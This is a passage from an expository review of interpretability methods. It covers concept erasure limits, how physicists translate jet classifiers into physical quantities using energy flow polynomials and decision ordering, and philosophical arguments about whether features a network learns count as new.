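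Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that a feature can be removed perfectly if the edited representation is independent of the feature and the two together are enough to reconstruct the original exactly. Their proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the feature from the start. If it isn't, no method can both keep all of it and erase the feature completely. They add that training on finite data may not reach these ideal conditions. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that removing a feature so that no nonlinear model can recover it, without destroying other information, is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

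Even when a feature is successfully removed, the remaining representation can be less useful for other tasks. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) compared methods for removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before removal, nonlinear classifiers identified gender with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The reported settings reduced this to between 54 and 59 per cent, where chance was 53.5, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell, from 80 per cent to between 51 and 66 per cent. On a similar task, LEACE, which removed only linear information about gender, had lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

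Some of this cost is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can remain:

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

X is the original representation, A is the feature to remove, and Z is the representation after removal. If X contains 10 bits of information and 3 of them concern A, Z can keep at most 7, and for some data it may have to keep fewer. The proof assumes that the set of possible representations is finite and that no representation occurs with two different values of A.

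The problem is worse when the feature is closely related to the target, as a good domain feature will be. He et al. prove that removing such a feature across all cases must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the feature partly readable among cases with the same label. In their chest X-ray data, 1,253 of the 1,423 X-rays with a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat a collapsed lung, also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE removed linear information about the tube, a linear model's AUC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The same removal would therefore suggest heavy reliance on the tube if the linear model made the prediction, but almost none if the neural network did.

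He and colleagues also tried removing the feature only among cases with the same label. The linear model then kept an AUC of 0.865, and the tube was about as readable within each diagnosis as after ordinary LEACE. The advantage appeared mainly when the feature and the label were strongly related. This makes the approach promising for ECGs, although it has the same weakness against nonlinear models. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps the representation's covariance with the target unchanged. Once He and colleagues retrained the linear models, a method of this kind scored within 0.009 of LEACE.

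### What the remaining performance can show

Complete removal would make good performance strong evidence for new information. If Z is independent of the known features F, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y|F)

so whatever the representation can tell about the target Y by itself is at most what it adds to the known features. If it predicts Y at all, it adds something.

Accuracy can fall to chance when known features are removed from a representation, even if what remains contains a great deal of new information. In the two-coin example, coin b alone predicts nothing, but it adds a full bit once the classifier has coin a.

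| Performance after removal | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Something outside the removed features predicts the target | Nonlinear traces, a second copy of the feature, or a known feature missing from the list |
| Falls partly | The removed features, or content tied to them, supplied some of the performance | A mixture of incomplete removal and damage to other features |
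| Collapses | Little of the performance was independent of the removed features | New content lost with the old, features that work only in combination, or general damage |

To check for nonlinear traces, researchers can train several flexible probes to recover the removed feature on new cases. If the probes succeed, the network's remaining performance may come from the feature itself. If they fail, that is evidence only against the kinds of trace they could detect. Reweighting leaves the feature in the signal, where probes will still find it, so researchers should instead test whether the feature still helps to predict the label in the weighted data, including in combination with other variables. If the feature is measured badly, signal and background that match on the measured value may still differ in the true one.

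A network may also store the same feature in more than one place, or rebuild it after removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Even if BERT had still predicted words well after such an edit, that would not have shown that it didn't use parts of speech. Removing the feature from every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did, prevents some of this recovery but is also more likely to damage something else.

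If performance collapses when researchers remove the known features, the most useful check is to remove all but one domain feature they know is real and see whether the network still learns it. If it does not, the experiment could easily have missed a new feature too.

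## Translating a jet classifier into physical quantities

Removing known features can show that a network relies on something else, but it can't identify what. Particle physicists can often find out, because theory gives them a nearly complete list of the quantities a network could compute from a jet. They can search this list for quantities that capture what the known features miss.

### What physicists measure in a jet

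Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce quarks and gluons, each of which turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles, before reaching the detector. Heavier particles can produce jets too. For example, a W boson can decay into two quarks, and if it is moving fast enough, their sprays merge into a single jet with two dense cores, or prongs. The detector records only the spray, so physicists have to work out from its shape what produced it. Common tasks are to separate W, Z or top-quark jets from ordinary ones, and quark jets from gluon jets.

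Physicists have defined many quantities for this purpose, including a jet's mass, its width and its number of particles. They prefer quantities that are infrared and collinear safe ("safe" for short). A safe quantity stays the same if the jet gains a particle with almost no energy, or if one particle splits into two that travel in exactly the same direction. *Scaling Laws in Jet Classification* (2023) explains that the usual calculations fail for both events because the probabilities of these events become infinite. A jet's total energy is safe. The standard example of an unsafe quantity is its number of particles, which either event raises by one.

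### A list of every safe quantity

Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, introduced a systematic list of safe quantities. Each polynomial corresponds to a drawing of dots joined by lines. A dot stands for a sum over the jet's particles, weighted by z, each particle's share of the jet's momentum at right angles to the beam. A line stands for θ, the angular distance between the particles at its two ends. Two dots joined by two lines give

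Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ θᵢⱼ²

For example, a jet might contain two particles that carry 70 and 30 per cent of its momentum and are 0.5 apart. When i and j are the same particle, the distance is zero, so only two terms remain. Each equals 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5², or 0.0525, so the polynomial is 0.105. In a narrow jet, half of this number is approximately the square of the ratio of the jet's mass to its momentum. The mass is therefore √0.0525, or about 0.23, times the momentum. If the momentum is 350 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for both), the mass is about 80 GeV, close to the mass of a W boson.

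If the second particle splits into two that carry 20 and 10 per cent and travel in the same direction, each half of the sum becomes 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5², which is still 0.0525. The polynomial has the same value, although the jet now has three particles instead of two.

A triangle of three dots gives zero for both jets. The particles in each jet point in only two directions, so at least two corners of the triangle share a direction, and the line between them has length zero. The triangle's value is positive only for jets whose particles point in three or more directions, which makes it useful for detecting a third prong.

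Komiske and colleagues proved that a weighted sum of these polynomials can approximate any safe quantity as closely as desired, if the particles have negligible mass. The full list is infinite, but only 1,000 polynomials have seven lines or fewer. Weighted sums of these reproduced the jet mass and two other safe quantities with correlations above 0.98 (leaving out the most extreme predictions). They reproduced the number of particles less well, as expected for an unsafe quantity. Weighted sums also separated different kinds of jet about as well as neural networks did. Many of the polynomials overlap, and Cal, Thaler and Waalewijn note in *Power Counting Energy Flow Polynomials* (2022) that a small subset is often enough for a given task.

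### Adding quantities until nothing improves

In *How Much Information is in a Jet?*, Datta and Larkoski (2017) tested how many infrared- and collinear-safe quantities a classifier needs. They added quantities in stages until performance stopped improving, a point they call saturation.

The arrangement of M particles within a jet takes 3M − 4 numbers to describe: two numbers for two particles, five for three and eight for four. Datta and Larkoski used quantities called N-subjettiness, which measure how far the jet's momentum is spread from N chosen axes. For two particles and one axis, two of these quantities are

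τ₁ = 2z(1 − z)θ and τ₂ = z(1 − z)θ²

For the two-particle jet above, they equal 0.21 and 0.0525. Dividing twice the second by the first gives the distance, 0.5. The product z(1 − z) must then be 0.21, which gives the shares of 70 and 30 per cent. The two numbers therefore describe the arrangement completely.

Datta and Larkoski trained a network to separate Z-boson jets from ordinary ones, using about 7.9 million simulated jets. They gave it the jet mass and enough quantities to describe two particles, then three, and so on up to six. Performance rose until there were enough quantities to describe four particles, then levelled off even as the number of quantities rose from 8 to 14. A deeper network and a different learning method levelled off at the same point. With a second simulator and a tenth of the data, performance levelled off at three or four particles.

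This is good evidence that further safe quantities would add little for this task, but weaker evidence about unsafe ones, which the list can only partly express. The plateau might also reflect the limits of current learning methods, so physicists have tried to estimate the best performance any classifier could reach. In theory, the best classifier ranks jets by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that exact jet if it is of one kind, divided by the probability if it is of the other. Nobody can calculate this ratio for real jets, so *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) uses artificial jets from a generator whose probabilities are known.

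Results from generators of that type suggested that current classifiers fall far short of the limit for top-quark jets. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) used a different type and found that the best classifier was within a factor of two of the limit. It found no evidence of a much higher limit. *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (2026) extends the comparison to other kinds of jet.

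### Measuring whether two classifiers agree

Physicists had six established quantities for separating W-boson jets from ordinary ones: the jet mass, four ratios that compare correlations among the particles' energies and angles, and an N-subjettiness measure. A convolutional network given each jet as a 32 × 32 image did slightly but reliably better than all six combined, which made the task a good case for finding a missing quantity. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) set out to identify that quantity.

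They needed a measure of whether two classifiers make the same decisions, since two classifiers can have the same AUC and be wrong about different jets. Their measure, average decision ordering (ADO), uses pairs of one W jet, x, and one ordinary jet, x′:

ADO(f, g) = average of Θ[(f(x) − f(x′)) × (g(x) − g(x′))]

Here f and g are the two classifiers' scores, and Θ is 1 if the product is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. ADO is therefore the share of pairs that the two classifiers put in the same order. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0.5 means no more agreement than chance. Below 0.5, the two scores tend to order pairs oppositely, so Faucett and colleagues subtract the value from 1.

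Suppose there are only four jets:

| Jet | Network's score | Candidate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| W jet A | 0.9 | 12 |
| W jet B | 0.6 | 5 |
| Ordinary jet C | 0.7 | 9 |
| Ordinary jet D | 0.2 | 7 |

The network orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. The candidate quantity orders only two correctly, for an AUC of 0.5. But the two agree on every pair except B and D, so the ADO is 0.75. Both order B and C incorrectly, which counts as agreement because the aim is to reproduce the network's decisions, including its mistakes.

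### The seventh quantity

Faucett and colleagues trained a small network on the six established quantities and collected pairs that it ordered differently from the image network. They calculated the ADO between the image network and each of 7,545 polynomials on a random sample of 50 million of these pairs. They then added the polynomial with the highest ADO to the six quantities and retrained the small network. Restricting the search to pairs the networks ordered differently matters because a polynomial could score well over all pairs just by repeating what the six quantities already did.

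The candidates included unsafe variants of the polynomials, which raise each particle's momentum share to a power other than 1. The winner was one of these:

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

summed over all choices of four particles a, b, c and d, including repeats. The drawing is a triangle with a fourth dot attached to one corner. Adding this quantity closed most of the gap in AUC:

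| Inputs | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.81 |
| Six established quantities | 0.9504 | 0.97 |
| Six plus the best safe polynomial | 0.9507 | 0.97 |
| Six plus number of particles | 0.9525 | 0.97 |
| Six plus the winning polynomial | 0.9528 | 0.97 |
| Image network | 0.9531 | 1 |

The remaining difference of 0.0003 is no larger than the uncertainty. The formula has a fairly clear physical meaning. Because of the triangle, it is zero unless the jet's particles point in at least three directions, so it measures how far a jet departs from the two prongs expected of a W boson. Squaring the momentum shares gives energetic particles more weight. A particle with half the jet's momentum counts 25 times as much as one with a tenth, instead of five times. The square root gives small angles more influence. Physicists had paid little attention to quantities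 of this kind. The one exception with squared shares ignores angles, and it ranked 5,610th.

However, the number of particles came third and worked almost as well. Physicists already knew that it helps to separate quark jets from gluon jets, but it was not among the six. Faucett and colleagues suggest that better descriptions of either the W jets or the ordinary quark and gluon jets could close the gap. This is plausible, but it also means that a quantity physicists already had could explain nearly all of the network's advantage. To find out whether the winning polynomial adds anything, they would need to give it to a classifier that already has the number of particles.

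The ADO stayed at 0.971, so the new classifier still disagreed with the image network on about 3 per cent of pairs. A classifier can therefore match a network's performance without making all the same decisions. Some of this disagreement may be random. Training a second copy of the image network from different starting weights would help to show how much.

Faucett and colleagues also conclude that unsafe information seems essential for closing the gap, since the best safe polynomial barely helped. But they added only one polynomial to the six, and several safe ones together might have helped more. *Is infrared-collinear safe information all you need for jet classification?* (2023) describes a classifier that first groups nearby particles, which makes its input safe. It matched a version with unsafe input on several jet tasks.

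### Why not search with the right answers?

Because the simulated jets come with correct labels, one can also search without the network, for polynomials that correct the current classifier's mistakes. Faucett and colleagues compared the two approaches, starting from only the jet's mass and momentum, which together gave an AUC of 0.9119. The search guided by the network reached an AUC of 0.9504 after five polynomials, the same as the six established quantities, and 0.9528 after seven, with an ADO of 0.974. The search guided by the labels never exceeded an AUC of 0.951.

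The label-guided search stalls because some mistakes are unavoidable. A W jet occasionally looks just like a typical gluon jet, and even the best possible classifier will rank it incorrectly. As the search corrects the avoidable mistakes, the unavoidable ones make up a growing share of the rest, and no polynomial can fix them. The network makes most of the unavoidable mistakes too, so a search guided by disagreements with the network can ignore those.

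A third approach trained a new classifier for every candidate at every step. It matched the network with only six polynomials, but it was so slow that the guided searches finished before it completed its first step, even though it considered only 486 candidates.

The network-guided search from scratch chose different kinds of quantities than physicists had. Its first choice was an unsafe polynomial with squared momentum shares, and its third was the number of particles. It chose no safe polynomial until the fourth step. Part of the reason may be that the list contained four times as many unsafe polynomials as safe ones. The search also scores polynomials one at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together.

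### Five directions in a quark-gluon network

*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025) starts from a network's learned representation instead of its decisions. The network, ParticleNet-Lite, distinguishes quark jets from gluon jets. Gluons carry a larger colour charge (the charge behind the strong nuclear force) than quarks, so they radiate more and produce jets with more particles. The network receives the position, momentum, energy, charge and type of each particle. It compares each particle with its nearest neighbours and averages the results into 64 numbers per jet.

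The team rewrote these 64 numbers as principal components. A new classifier that received only five components had an AUC of 0.902, about the same as the full network, and three were enough for an AUC above 0.89. A direction with little variance can contain everything useful in a layer, but here the other 59 directions added almost nothing. Vent and colleagues then looked for the physical quantity that best matched each of the five:

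| Component | Best match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of particles | 0.95 |
| 2 | Jet width, adjusted for the number of particles | 0.84 |
| 3 | A mix of fragmentation measures, adjusted for both of the above | 0.68 |
| 4 | No clear match | 0.21 |
| 5 | Share of the energy carried by charged particles | 0.23 |

Fragmentation here means how the jet's momentum is divided among its particles. The first match is convincing, because a correlation of 0.95 means that the number of particles explains about 90 per cent of the component's variation. The third is much looser, because the mix explains only about 46 per cent and the researchers arrived at it after trying various combinations. The last two components remain largely unexplained.

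Correlation with a quantity also cannot show that the network uses it. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer more directly, combining probes for jet quantities with experiments that switch off parts of the network.

Known quantities did not fully replace the learned ones. The number of particles alone gave an AUC of 0.841, and seven named quantities together gave 0.884, compared with 0.903 for the network. The gap between the seven quantities and the network is about seven times as large as the one in the W-boson study. Energy flow polynomials are not ideal for closing it, because they use only momentum and direction, while this network also receives each particle's type and charge.

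### From quantities to formulas

Vent and colleagues also looked for short formulas that could replace the network. They used symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as the numbers in it. The program they used, PySR, keeps a population of candidate formulas, repeatedly changes them and favours those that are accurate and short. It measures length by counting symbols, so 3 × x + a has a length of five.

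One formula with two quantities was tanh(0.26D/n²), where n is the number of particles divided by 100, D is larger when a few particles carry most of the momentum, and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. The score falls as n rises, as expected, because jets with many particles usually come from gluons. This formula had an AUC of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.839 for n alone. D is a good classifier alone, with an AUC of 0.807, but its information is mostly already in n. A ratio of two width measures, r, had an AUC of only 0.637 alone, but adding it to n raised the AUC to 0.860, more than adding any other quantity did.

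Given all seven quantities, PySR found

0.89 tanh³[0.008C² / (D²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008Sr + 0.56/n] + 0.061

where C measures how momentum and angles vary together across pairs of particles, and S measures the variety of particle types. The formula leaves out two of the seven quantities and still has an AUC of 0.874, the same as a small network given all seven without rescaling. But five runs of the search produced five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874, so the terms in any one of them are probably not steps in a network's calculation. PySR was also imitating the small network, and not ParticleNet-Lite itself. The formulas show that a short expression can combine five known quantities well, but they don't explain what ParticleNet-Lite does beyond the seven.

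A test with a second simulator suggests that much of this extra performance may be specific to the first. Pythia and Herwig are two standard programs for simulating jets, and they use different models of how quarks and gluons turn into observable particles. Vent and colleagues trained on Pythia jets and tested on both:

| Classifier | AUC on Pythia jets | AUC on Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet-Lite | 0.903 | 0.804 |
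| Small network with seven quantities | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| Formula | 0.874 | 0.801 |

Every classifier did worse on Herwig, but ParticleNet-Lite's performance dropped the most, and its lead over the formula shrank from 0.029 to 0.003. Principal components calculated from Pythia jets remained useful for classifying Herwig jets. The main directions therefore seem to reflect something common to both simulators, but most of what the network had learned beyond the seven quantities helped it little on Herwig jets. Only data from real collisions could show which simulator models those details more accurately.

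### Why other fields can't easily copy this

Reweighting the data can show that the known quantities are not enough, and searching a complete list can then identify a candidate for what is missing. Faucett and colleagues point out that if the search fails, the network either uses something outside the list or combines the listed quantities in a complicated way. The search can find only features that people can write down, but whether that makes them less new is a separate question.

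Few fields have such a list. Physicists can build one because a jet is simply an unordered set of particles, each with a momentum and a direction. Safety then rules out most possible functions, and for many purposes only the angles between particles matter, so 1,000 polynomials can cover much of what remains. An ECG has no comparable simplifications. One could list polynomials of the raw voltages, but a recording with 60,000 voltages has about 1.8 billion products of two voltages alone, and hardly any of them would mean anything to a cardiologist. The 245 standard measurements are meaningful, but there is no proof that they can express everything relevant in the signal.

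Physicists can also simulate millions of jets with known origins, so they can detect a difference in AUC of 0.0027. A hospital with data on a few thousand patients could not reliably measure a gap that small, let alone search for the quantity that closes it.

Average decision ordering would work in other fields, since it needs only a trained network, labelled cases and some candidate quantities. Cardiologists could use it to search for measurements that explain where an ECG network and their own formulas disagree. Finding one would be useful, but if they found none, they could not tell whether the network had learned a new feature or their list was missing a known one.

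## Whether a new feature is only a rephrasing of old ones

The polynomial that closed most of the gap in the W-boson study is a formula in momentum shares and angles, which physicists had measured all along. A sceptic could therefore call it a rephrasing of what they already knew. The same complaint works against any learned feature:

1. A learned feature is a function of the input.
2. The known features, taken together, fix whatever in the input matters for the task.
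3. A function of known features is not new.

If all three premises are true, a network learns nothing useful that is new, because any part of a learned feature that helps with the task is a function of the known features.

### What a network can add to its input

The first premise is true of a trained network, since the same recording always produces the same numbers. But the network learned its weights from other recordings. The Mayo age network's weights reflect the ages of hundreds of thousands of patients, and no single ECG contains the relation between voltages and age. A cardiologist with the same recording might not know which of the many possible functions to compute.

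Information theory has a precise version of this premise, called the data processing inequality:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

No layer of a network can add information about the target that was absent from its input, because each layer computes its output from that input alone.

The inequality doesn't limit what a network can add to the known features, because specialists compute those from the input too. Suppose every recording in a study has an average RR interval of 800 milliseconds. Half the recordings have a steady rhythm, with four intervals of 800, and half have an irregular one, with intervals of 600, 1,000, 700 and 900. The target is whether the rhythm is irregular. The recording contains one bit of information about the target, the average contains none, and a learned feature that measures variation contains the whole bit. The inequality holds because neither feature contains more information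 about the target than the recording does. It would rule out only a feature that detected the irregular rhythm from the average alone.

### Do the known features keep everything that matters?

The premise that they do is false in this example because the average discards information. Most known features do too, but much of what they discard may be noise, so the loss matters only if some of it is relevant to the task.

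One way to tell whether a feature is new is to collect recordings that match on every known feature and check whether anything else in the signal predicts the target. A difference in outcomes isn't enough, since two patients with identical ECGs can still have different outcomes. Exact matches are rare when there are many known features, so researchers use residual tests instead. They could also build an artificial recording from the known features alone and run the network on it. If the network still predicts as well, the known features contain enough information for its prediction. If it does worse, either the known features leave out useful information or the artificial recording was too unlike a real one.

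Whether the premise is true depends on the task. It is provably true for a two-particle jet, because two numbers completely describe the jet's arrangement. It may be nearly true for atrial fibrillation, where hand-made features outperformed the network. It was false for the mug shots, where the network improved predictions of judges' decisions beyond what the listed facial features allowed.

A sceptic can always defend the premise by counting every voltage as a known feature, but then the argument depends entirely on the claim that no function of known features is new.

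### Old quantities and new functions

That claim proves too much. Body-mass index is a function of weight and height, so it would never have been new, not even in 1835. Neither would entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It is a function of probabilities, which mathematicians had studied for centuries:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

If four messages have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. A binary code must therefore use at least 1.75 digits per message on average. Giving each message its own two-digit code uses 2. The probabilities always determined this limit, but people could not calculate it until they knew which function of the probabilities to use.

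Chess is an even starker case. AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, which are short and fully known. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that by the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although it came to play better than any human. They think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and that the error comes from assuming that observers have unlimited computing power.

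When computing power is limited, two features can carry the same information and still differ greatly in how useful they are. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. The primes and their product determine each other, so ordinary information theory treats them as equivalent. Xu and colleagues show that one variable can provide much more usable information about a second than the second provides about the first.

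Finzi and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They started with a random row of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated every cell 48 times with a fixed rule that depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. Then they trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly. Under another, they made no progress. Under a third, they improved slowly throughout training, which suggests that they were finding structure gradually. The first row determines the last in all three cases, so calling the last row "a function of known features" doesn't distinguish an obvious restatement from a pattern that takes a lot of work to find.

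So the sceptical argument fails as a general proof, because its last premise is correct if "new" means new information but wrong if it means a new combination. Some functions of known features are still only rephrasings. Heart rate in beats per minute, for example, is 60 divided by the RR interval in seconds, so a network that computed it from that interval would not have learned a meaningfully new feature. Usable information alone can't identify such cases, because a linear model that already has the RR interval would still gain a little from heart rate.

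### Measuring novelty by the length of a definition

The main fix is to treat novelty as a matter of degree. The longer a feature's shortest definition in terms of known features, the newer it is. The mathematical basis is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The relevant version is K(Z|F), the length of the shortest program that computes the learned feature Z from the known features F.

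*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a form of the data processing inequality for this measure, in which processing one object can increase its information about another by at most about the length of the processing program. A formula can therefore add only a little information by this measure unless it is long.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has 1,024 symbols: 245 ECG measurements, the operations of arithmetic and several hundred rounded constants. Picking one symbol out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. A network might learn the following features:

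| Learned feature | Definition | Symbols | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT interval corrected for heart rate | QT ÷ √RR | 4 | 40 bits |
| Weighted sum of all the measurements | w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₄₅f₂₄₅ | 979 | 9,790 bits |

The corrected QT interval, a standard formula in cardiology, is the QT interval divided by the square root of the RR interval. With a QT interval of 0.36 seconds and an RR interval of 0.81 seconds, it equals 0.40. The weighted sum needs 245 weights, 245 measurements, 245 multiplication signs and 244 plus signs. If a longer formula means a newer feature, the weighted sum is far newer than the corrected QT interval, unless someone finds a shorter formula that gives the same values as the sum.

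It takes 40 bits to pick out one of the roughly trillion possible strings of four symbols. Most of those strings are meaningless, but somebody still had to find the useful one, so body-mass index can count as a modest novelty despite its short formula.

The criterion has serious problems. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so a formula shows only that the shortest definition is no longer than that formula. A long definition also doesn't make a feature useful. A weighted sum with random weights has a definition just as long and probably predicts nothing, so the criterion makes sense only for features that improve predictions on new cases. A short definition can also be hard to use. "The larger prime factor of this number" is short, but the factor may take too long to compute. A definition should count as a rephrasing only if people can also compute it in a reasonable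 time.

### Goodman's "grue"

Length also depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if people observe it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. The definition of "bleen" swaps the two colors.

Goodman was concerned with prediction. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements lead to different predictions about emeralds first observed after the date.

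The length of a definition, and whether it mentions a date, depend on which terms are basic, so neither is a good reason to reject "grue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed before the date, and otherwise bleen". In the earlier coin example, y needs the formula a + b − 2ab if a and b are the basic terms, but b needs the formula a + y − 2ay if a and y are. A learned feature with a long definition in the vocabulary of cardiology could likewise be a single word in another.

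A mathematical reply is that the choice of language can change the length of a definition only by a limited amount. If two languages can each express any computation, a definition in one can be converted to the other by adding a translation program, whose length doesn't depend on the feature. If that program takes 500 bits in either direction, a feature with a 40-bit definition in one language needs at most 540 bits in the other, while a feature with a 9,790-bit definition still needs at least 9,290, so the first feature has the shorter definition in both languages. But if the definitions were 40 and 400 bits, the order could reverse in the other language.

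Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, take this result to mean that length is still a relatively objective measure, though they accept that the choice of language matters in practice. This seems too optimistic for learned features, because a critic could choose a language that has one word for the feature in question. The translation program would then have to contain the feature's full definition, so the limit would be too loose to show whether the feature is new.

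Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have long used it, and words for the same property, in successful predictions. Some philosophers say instead that certain groupings, called natural kinds, exist whatever language people use. That would single out the right vocabulary, but there is no agreed list of natural kinds for heartbeats. Entrenchment is more practical here, because the right language for judging whether a feature is new to cardiology is the one cardiologists used before the network found it.

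### Can anyone learn a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further than the sceptic about networks and argued that people can't learn new concepts either. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he assumed that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses. A learner has to state each hypothesis in concepts it already has, so it can recombine those concepts but never acquire a new basic one. Fodor also came to believe that most everyday concepts are basic, and therefore that even "carburettor" is innate.

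Fodor later decided that the argument didn't need the claim about basic concepts. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), a symposium transcript, he argues that learning the concept of a bachelor would mean confirming that it stands for unmarried men. But anyone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept, so there is nothing left to learn. Fodor allows that people might acquire concepts in some other way, such as through an experience that triggers them.

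Rule and Piantadosi note that the argument applies to networks too. A network's design determines every combination of weights it could have, and training only moves it from one combination to another.

The psychologist Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) and defended the reply in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014). She denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. An animal that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it without comparing hypotheses. She also denies that every new concept must be built logically from old ones. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds with little meaning. They then match the first few words to small groups of objects and extend the pattern to larger numbers. Carey calls this bootstrapping and argues that it produces number concepts the child could not previously express.

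Georges Rey objected that the child must have possessed these concepts all along, because they were possible outcomes of its development, and that learning only made them available for use. Carey answers that this sense of "possessed" is "unproblematic, but empty", since everyone agrees that people can develop the concepts they do develop. The same answer works against the sceptic who doubts that learned features are new, because the known measurements "contain" every function of them in the same empty sense.

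A more direct problem with Fodor's bachelor argument is its assumption that anyone who considers a hypothesis was already able to consider it. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) points out that people can do something by luck without having the ability to do it. A learner that samples hypotheses at random could stumble on the right one and only afterwards gain the ability to return to it at will.

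Rule and Piantadosi suggest measuring how much of a concept someone already has:

degree of possession = T − R

T is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R is the part that the learner still has to get from elsewhere. For example, the text of *The Hobbit* takes about 587,000 bits to specify. A word processor can produce the text, but the typist has to supply nearly all of those bits. With a program that has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user only has to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can produce the book, but the second clearly contains much more of it.

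For a learned feature, R is the information that specialists would still need to arrive at it. R is tiny for heart rate if they already have the RR interval, but could be thousands of bits for a weighted sum of 245 measurements. R also shrinks once they have a name for the feature. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine only five symbols at a time. It can't express an idea that needs six, but if it names two groups of three, it can combine the two names. Naming a feature can similarly help specialists arrive at further features, even though it adds no information about any patient.

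### Do people need new words for machine concepts?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for the concepts that machines use. They concede that ordinary words may be able to describe these concepts, but the descriptions could be long and cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Combinations such as "houseboat" would also be much harder to form. To survive, a new word has to be general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

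In one demonstration, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it. They trained one such word on answers that the model itself had rated highly. When prompts asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, the model rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite. The difference is small, and people can't tell from it what the word means.

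A follow-up tested whether ordinary language could replace such words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven styles of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong. They prompted the model to describe each word, had a second model condense the descriptions, and used the result in place of the word. They then measured how far each version moved the model from its normal answers towards the training examples:

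| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The best one-word synonym | 39% |
| The first synonym | 25% |

Long descriptions therefore captured most of what the new words did, while single existing words usually did not. This fits the idea that rephrasing is possible but takes many words. Some descriptions did much worse than the average, though. For a new word that made the model use "like" more often, the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 103 per cent for the new word itself. The researchers also chose styles that people already have names for, so the experiment can't show that ordinary language would work as well for a concept that only machines have.

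A short definition shows that a feature is a rephrasing of what specialists know only if the specialists can understand and apply it. In one experiment, a model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened a different model's answers, even though "lack" would mean nothing to a person as a definition of the word.

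### What a fair test has to fix in advance

Anyone can make a feature look old or new by changing the vocabulary used to describe it, so researchers should fix that vocabulary before they examine the feature. They need a dated list of known features, the operations allowed, and a rule for how much each symbol adds to a formula's complexity. Constants should count towards complexity too, because a formula with enough of them can fit almost anything.

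Researchers also need to decide how closely a definition must match a feature. The number of particles in a jet accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the main direction of the quark-gluon network. That direction is a rephrasing with a one-symbol definition if 90 per cent is enough, but not if the test requires 99 per cent, unless someone finds a better formula. The unexplained 10 per cent might also be useful for predicting the target, so the definition should predict the target as well as the feature does. It should also pass these tests on data from another hospital or simulator, because two quantities can match in one dataset only because they happen to vary together there.

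The cut-off for length is harder to choose. One approach is to take features that specialists adopted in the past and measure how long their definitions would have been in the vocabulary specialists had at some earlier date. A cut-off that would class most of those features as rephrasings is too strict.

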